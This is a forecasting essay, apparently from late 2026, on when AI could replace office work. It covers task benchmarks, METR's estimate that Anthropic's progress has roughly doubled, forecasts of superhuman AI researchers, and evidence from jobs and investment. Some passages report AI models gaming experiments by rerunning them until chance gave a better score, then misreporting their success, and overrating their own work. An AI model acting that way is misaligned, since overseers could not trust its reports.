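| Catches 40% of mistakes, one retry | 96.9% | 73% |
| Catches 80% of mistakes, one retry | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 80% of mistakes, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 90% |
| Catches all mistakes, one retry | 99.75% | 98% |

Retries after the first add almost nothing, because the checker missed most of the remaining mistakes. A better checker helps much more.

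The figures also hold only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an AI that misunderstood the eligibility rules may well make the same mistake again. If the checker catches 80 percent of mistakes but a retry works only half the time, the chance of getting the whole application right falls from 89 to 74 percent. On the other hand, mistakes may cluster in a few unusual applications instead of spreading evenly. The AI would then get more than 60 percent of applications right without any checking. An office could send the unusual ones to a person if it could recognise them in advance.

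The checker can be another AI, as in the July version of the RLI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that a separate critic improved the results. But such a checker can be very unreliable. People must have rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the Center's automated judge accepted.

If a person checks the AI's work, the number of jobs the AI could replace depends mostly on how long the checking takes. Suppose each of the ten steps takes an official an hour, and the official can reliably check the AI's version in ten minutes. Checking an application takes 100 minutes, and redoing the steps that went wrong takes another 30 on average, so one official could handle between four and five times as many applications as before. If checking takes 45 minutes per step because the official has to reread the whole file, the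 total is 480 minutes instead of 600, which saves only a fifth of the time with the same AI and the same error rate.

### What the tests leave out

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, meaning AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick adds that this definition excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. Tests of office work have similar gaps, which affect the two milestones differently.

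Most tests don't measure whether an AI can learn on the job, because it starts each task without experience from earlier ones. A new employee in a planning department may be slow at first, but after six months knows which developers submit incomplete drawings and which objections the committee takes seriously. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests for such learning by having models play the same complex board game repeatedly. As of July, there was little evidence that the models learned from experience.

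This matters for the capability milestone because many employees become competent only through experience, but a board game is a limited test of it. Giving the AI the employer's records would help more in a claims office, which already writes down its decisions, than in a department whose staff have written down little of what they know.

The RLI excludes work that involves direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring. Many office jobs include calming angry customers by email or working out what a vague client wants, and an AI that could not do this would fall short of the capability milestone in those jobs. A client may also stay with an accountant they have known for 15 years, even if an AI is just as good at accounting. That loyalty would delay only the deployment milestone.

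Accountability mainly affects deployment. If the law requires a qualified person to sign a company's accounts, a person must still sign them even if an AI prepares them perfectly. Accountability also overlaps somewhat with capability, because whoever is responsible for a piece of work has to notice when it has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra did not do that when it treated its own faulty set-up as a discovery. A legal duty to have a person approve every grant could keep officials in their jobs even after the AI made fewer mistakes than they did. The number of officials would then depend on how thoroughly the law required them to read each file.

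## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Tests on office work show what AI could do at the time of testing. How soon the scores rise depends on how quickly AI improves, which may be changing because AI companies now use AI in much of their own research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies on this estimate more than on any other evidence.

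### How the feedback works

Researchers improve an AI model by thinking of changes, writing the code and running experiments to see which changes help. If AI does part of this work, an AI company gets more research done and builds better AI, which can then do a larger part. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Experiments also need computing power, and a company does not get more chips just because its researchers work faster.

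A simple model combines these effects. Let S be how capable an AI the company can get from a fixed amount of computing power, L the research labour (including AI's), and C the computing power for experiments. The growth rate of S is

g = k × L^α × C^(1−α) / S^β

Here α is the importance of labour relative to computing power, β is how quickly the problems get harder, and k is a constant. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling S doubles L, because the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If C stays fixed, g is proportional to S^(α−β). Growth speeds up if α is larger than β, slows down if α is smaller, and stays steady if they are equal.

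Suppose S now doubles every four months and α is 0.5. At a steady pace, ten doublings take 40 months. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 30 months. If β is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 56 months. Nobody has measured β for AI research precisely enough to tell which case applies.

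Even if the feedback dies out, AI will keep improving as long as companies keep adding chips. Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's original time-horizon study, notes that computing power is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45 for computing power, this growth alone increases research input about 1.6-fold a year.

While people still do some of the research, L also depends on how much AI speeds them up. Doubling their speed once raises g at first, but the increase fades because they reach the harder problems sooner. A company can sustain a faster pace only if its AI keeps increasing researchers' speed, or if it adds chips or staff more quickly than before.

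### Earlier models based on computing power

Early forecasters had no measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, so they had to assume a figure or leave the effect out. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, left it out of her 2020 forecast of transformative AI. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a reference point. Her lowest estimate was based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and her highest on all the computation in the evolution of animal brains. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make such a training run affordable, which gave a median of about 2050.

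In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in AI research and the wider economy as companies train larger systems, and this automation speeds up further AI research. His central estimate was about three years for AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it.

Both models depended on an estimate of how much computing power transformative AI would require. Plausible estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and nobody could check them. Recent forecasts depend less on this estimate because they start from how fast AI companies are progressing.

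### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with employees. It also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

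The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
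| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores, not Anthropic's, would be misleading, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

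Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

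Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

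METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

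Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In April it said that AI's acceleration of its research was well short of a sustained doubling. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this judgement. By early November it was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

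AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. News coverage often left out that the estimate covers scores on well-specified tasks, and that METR is uncertain how those scores relate to wider real-world ability.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of AI progress, AI must make researchers more than twice as fast. Capabilities improve through better software and larger training runs, and faster researchers directly improve only the software. Software research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace if software accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two thirds.

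Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. The remaining problems also get harder after several months of faster progress, so the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times, with each researcher doing ten days of work in a day. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

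Kwa's July estimate is lower and is based on how much code engineers write. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before AI coding tools. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the standard economic formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times. On Kwa's assumptions, this would make overall research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require a speed-up of about 3.5 times. Cotra's figure is higher because it also accounts for training compute and for problems getting harder.

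Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa estimates very roughly that AI might use 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same function. Correcting for that lowers the researchers' speed-up to about two times. Staff may also use AI to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as one that charts how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though some METR colleagues disagree.

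Surveys of researchers are also unreliable. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as meaning that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, which it considers very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

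The best-known evidence that self-reports of AI's effect on productivity can be wrong is an experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, but people could still misjudge how much AI helps them.

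METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the results unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who still took part were probably those AI helped least.

A pilot in November avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

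This is direct evidence that a better model makes people faster at one kind of AI research. It does not show how much faster they are than people working without AI. The task also had a clear numerical goal, which suits AI, and nobody had to decide whether the goal was worth pursuing.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues first worked out how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how the causes combine. They use 1.7, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

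They then combine several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
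| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point gained on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

When they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the last method gives a later date, because most of the runs it had kept had larger speed-ups. All the forecasters involved now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

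The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them extend recent data from Anthropic, so their forecasts would all be too early if progress over the past year was unusually fast. One uses staff estimates, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too high. But most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their forecasts too late.

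The result also surprised the forecasters. In August even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Taken at face value, that probability would rise to 50 percent only if METR's evidence were at least 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. A speed-up at the bottom of METR's range would have been much less surprising, because if progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

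Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong. That is reasonable, because its 4 percent figure did not account for errors in the model itself. But they have not yet identified the error, and they still use the model for the February 2027 date, which comes from the small minority of runs that matched the new estimate.

### How the group's dates have moved

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

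| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028 |
| January 2026 | His median is December 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | His median for TED-AI moves about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again, with an even chance of SAR before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027, and a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

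The forecast date moved almost three years later over nine months, then about three years earlier over ten months. Much of the first change came with a new model in December 2025, in which AI speeds up research less before fully automating it. METR's estimate contradicts that assumption, which is why one report had such a large effect. If future measurements show a smaller speed-up, the group should move its dates later.

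### Evidence against a lasting acceleration

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in its October safety report for a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

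In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in these ways while DeepMind's index kept rising at the old rate, if scarce chips or harder problems cancelled out the gain. Something may also have changed since October, but Kavukcuoglu's remarks included no new measurement, so the October report remains the stronger evidence about DeepMind.

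In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for METR's result. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025.

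If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate or slow down. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should keep getting faster, and other companies with equally good AI should speed up too. DeepMind's steady index fits the catch-up explanation better. METR's report supports the AI explanation, but the evidence Anthropic removed includes the reasons for the report's 80 percent figure.

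*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that scores may have jumped when Mythos appeared because it used more computing power than the usual trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again as computing power returns to trend. However, METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which counts against this explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump fits well if progress was also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

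Tests of AI as an independent researcher show how much it still depends on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as useful as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. The better result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved at most 15 percent of the original technique's improvement after accounting for training time.

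Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then gave misleading accounts of their success, so a person would have to check everything they reported. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still did not match its results, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This was a single research problem, and the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because AI that cannot complete a project alone can still save a researcher weeks of coding. The result is harder to reconcile with a forecast of SAR in 2027, because a company could not rely on AI alone if people had to check everything it produced.

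### From AI research to office work

If AI progress has doubled in speed, forecasts based on the old pace are too late. How much too late depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues. Suppose office work needs Y more years of progress at the old pace. At a constant speed-up, the wait is Y divided by the speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast and its speed doubles again every year, the wait in years is

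T = log₂(1 + Y × ln 2 / 2)

| Years needed at the old pace | Constant 1.3 times | Constant 2 times | 2 times now, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 7.7 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 24 | 18.5 years | 12 years | 3.2 years |

An official who had expected the capability milestone in 24 years would still have more than a decade to prepare if the speed-up stayed at a factor of two. If it kept doubling, the milestone would arrive before the end of 2030. The last column is only an illustration, but it shows how someone who used to expect the milestone near mid-century could come to fear that it will arrive within five years.

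It is not yet clear whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details about obstacles, and a year is too short to show whether harder problems will eventually slow research more than better AI speeds it up.

To replace human researchers, AI also has to get better at judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Judgement is hard to train through reinforcement learning, and it was a weakness in the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues. Without that improvement, AI could still make human researchers much faster.

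Even a SAR might not be able to do most office work. Many AI experiments give a clear score within hours or days, but a planning department may not learn for years whether approving a development was a mistake. If an AI needed three years of recorded decisions and their results to learn the job, faster research would shorten the wait only if it led to a way to learn from fewer examples. Tadepalli objects to the 2027 forecast because of this need for data from other fields.

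Lifland and colleagues expect this step to be short because they think SAR and TED-AI could both arrive in 2027. An AI that surpassed the best human researchers might well find better ways to learn from little data, but nobody has observed such a system.

AI's success rate on freelance projects rose sixfold during the period when METR thinks Anthropic sped up, but better tools and larger budgets may explain part of the rise.

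Cost could widen the gap between the two milestones. Suppose a SAR costs $500 an hour to run and does the work of a researcher who costs the company $1,000 an hour. The company would save money by using it for research, but it would be too expensive to replace a claims clerk who costs $40 an hour. The capability milestone would also require AI that could do the clerk's job for $40 an hour or less. AI has been getting cheaper quickly, so the delay might be short, but the chips used to run it for insurers would not be available for research.

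## Evidence from jobs, adoption and investment

If AI became cheap and capable enough to replace office workers such as claims clerks, the effects should eventually appear in payrolls, company accounts and share prices. By mid-2026, American employers were hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI does best, but there was no large-scale loss of office jobs.

### The American job market in late 2026

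Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by 1 million over a year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* that, with so few new workers, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

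A shortage of workers could therefore explain why hiring stalled, but a shortage should push up pay, and hourly wages rose only 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. A single month is also weak evidence, since the number of jobs fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count may be too high or too low, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so. It also leaves out jobs that employers decided not to fill. Goldman estimates that there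 are 319,000 more construction jobs tied to data centres than the trend would predict, so the AI boom may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated.

People who lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have trouble finding new ones. Goldman found that their search takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and older are affected most (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

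### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Software developers are highly exposed and electricians are not. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) divided occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment using the payroll records of several million American workers.

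Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 this gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

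The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while dismissals and resignations did not increase. Young people's employment fell in occupations where workers mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This pattern suggests AI is part of the cause.

Education could be another part. In a related estimate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, but only 9 points further after they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll sample may also overstate the gap. From 2022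 to 2024 it showed a gap of 13 points, compared with 2 points in a large official survey, where the true figure could have been zero.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses official employment records. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The best evidence on people who graduated this year is a household survey analysed in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

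| Study | Groups compared | Result | Main rival explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace | Other changes affecting graduates |
| Tucker | Ages 22–24 in more and less exposed industries, by state | Employment down 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth, stable elsewhere | Trends dating from the pandemic; interest rates may explain up to a quarter |
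| Lambert and Schindler | Occupations, regions and firms with more and less exposure | Juniors' share of hires about 5 points lower by 2025 where exposure was much higher | Remote work, which removes most of the AI effect |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 | A survey this size could miss a modest effect |

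Remote work is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners from a distance, and the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI (the correlation is 0.77). When Lambert and Schindler included both factors in the same analysis, remote work still predicted a fall in junior hiring, but AI exposure often did not. The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

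In the payroll data, however, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. The gap also kept widening through June 2026, long after most offices had settled into new routines. AI probably caused some of the decline, and a larger share of it recently than in 2023, but no study has established how much.

AI exposure also seems to affect graduates' first jobs and how long people stay unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for new graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A downturn in the sectors that usually hire them could have a similar effect. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because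 people there take longer to find work. But less exposed workers account for roughly half of the fall in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs, according to *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026).

A fall in employment confined to young workers can be hard to see in national statistics. People aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups held less than 6 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample, so a 19 percent shortfall among them equals about 1 percent of all jobs. Many of the people affected will have found other work. The Dallas Fed estimated that the decline could explain only 0.1 percentage points of national unemployment.

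### Business adoption and productivity

Business surveys give very different AI adoption rates because their questions differ. The Census Bureau asks American firms of all sizes whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to about 10 percent in August 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI in some way.

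More than 80 percent of the firms in the executive survey reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could already do.

Controlled comparisons on particular tasks show larger gains from AI than estimates for the whole workforce. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. Researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that in late 2024 AI saved its users 5.4 percent of their working hours. Because most workers did not use it, this was 1.4 percent of all hours worked. National productivity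 growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

Humlum and Vestergaard studied the effect on workers more directly by surveying 25,000 people in Denmark across 11 AI-exposed occupations and matching their answers to official records. FAI's *The Bottom Rung* reports that they found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours. The study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot rule out effects from the much stronger agents of 2026.

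### How long high capability could leave national figures unchanged

Suppose AI could do half of all office work, office work made up 40 percent of working hours, and 5 percent of employers had reorganised to use AI fully. AI would then replace 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1 percent, of all working hours. If this happened over two or three years, it would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

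If the share of employers using AI doubled every year, AI would replace 2 percent of hours after one year, 4 percent after two and 8 percent after three. An effect that large would be obvious in employment or output. If employers adopted AI as slowly as they adopted the office computer, national figures could look normal for most of a decade.

This explanation is not needed for the weak effects in 2026, because AI still fails most freelance projects and falls short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Someone who expects the capability milestone in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 would both have predicted roughly the job market of November 2026, so the latest figures give little reason to prefer either date. The explanation will become harder to defend if cheap AI passes realistic tests of office work but employment and productivity have still barely changed three years later.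 It would then be more likely that the tests had missed something essential about the jobs, or that adoption takes decades.

### The case that adoption takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they clarified later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread through organisations only as fast as they can change.

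Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, people first using those products, and the products spreading through the economy. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a product takes longer because its developers must discover how it fails in real use. Organisations then have to change their procedures, contracts and job descriptions, often under rules that are stricter where mistakes would be more serious.

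One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. The hospital could have learned this only by trying the tool on real patients, and no improvement in the underlying AI would have made that trial unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does, so people could remain employed even as AI takes over more tasks.

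Their account fits the evidence so far. Many people use AI, but few employers have changed how they work because of it.

### The remote-worker reply

The strongest reply is that an employer could adopt a sufficiently capable AI the way it hires a remote worker. A factory that switched to electric motors had to move its machines, but an insurer can hire a claims handler who works from home by providing a login, a manager and some training, without changing the rest of the company. If an AI could read the same manuals, join the same calls and ask the same questions, the insurer could give it the job the same way.

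Like Scott Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that much more capable AI may arrive before companies have finished integrating today's weaker systems. In his version, this AI would be able to work like a remote colleague.

Remote work may have made it easier to adopt AI in this way. Companies that let staff work from home had to put their files, instructions and meetings online, where an AI can use them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

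Employers could replace office workers with AI without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of office staff leave each year and an employer uses AI instead of filling the vacancies, 51 percent of the original human jobs remain after three years (0.8³). These figures are illustrative, but employers have so far reduced young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI by hiring less.

The reply depends on AI having already reached the capability milestone. Current systems learn little from experience and need careful checking, so employers do have to reorganise around them. Legal accountability could delay adoption of even a fully competent AI. An insurer that trusts one new employee with 30 claims a day may also hesitate to trust one AI with all its claims. The reply is convincing for routine work that is already online and lightly regulated, where the gap between the two milestones could be a few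 years. For audits, benefit decisions and medical records, a much longer gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, is more plausible.

### Spending, revenue and share prices

Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as an informed bet on AI's future because investors lose money when they are wrong. Investment has grown quickly. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, according to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*. In early 2026 they planned total capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, most of it related to AI.

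The four companies' spending shows that they expect AI to be a very large business, but they could expect that without believing that AI will soon replace most office workers. Suppose American office workers earn $6 trillion a year, about half of the country's wages, and AI does half their work at half the price. AI companies would then take in $1.5 trillion a year from the United States alone. If chips and buildings last five years and the four companies keep spending $650 billion a year, they need to recover about $650 billion a year, plus running costs and profit. That is much less than $1.5 trillion, and some of it would come from advertising and ordinary cloud services.

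Revenue is a more direct measure of deployment. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026, about a fifteenth of the $1.5 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would reach $1.5 trillion in mid-2030, and if it tripled every year, around the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues use revenue similarly, as one of three methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding at the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, but nobody knows how much revenue an AI capable of this would bring in.

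Recent revenue growth is inconclusive evidence. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. But its annualized revenue was then roughly flat for two months, at about $50 billion, according to Fortune (December 2026). An earlier figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so adding the two companies' revenue can be misleading. Revenue can also understate how much office work AI does, because if competition makes AI very cheap, it could do a great deal of that work while its developers earn little.

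Investors became less enthusiastic in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). In the same weeks, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast much earlier.

The fall could mean that investors now think rapid automation is less likely. Suppose chip companies would be worth five times as much if AI soon took over office work as if it didn't. Their shares would lose a quarter of their value if investors cut the probability of that happening from 25 to 12.5 percent. But the shares would fall just as far if investors kept the probability at 25 percent and expected a quarter less profit whether or not it happened. Reuters (November 2026) attributed the sell-off to worries about financing,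 returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the construction of data centres, all of which investors could have without changing their minds about what AI will be able to do.

If investors confidently expected automation soon, they should also be selling shares in outsourcing firms and in software companies that charge for each employee who uses their product. They might still avoid AI companies for fear of new taxes, strict regulation or a price war.

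### The argument from real interest rates

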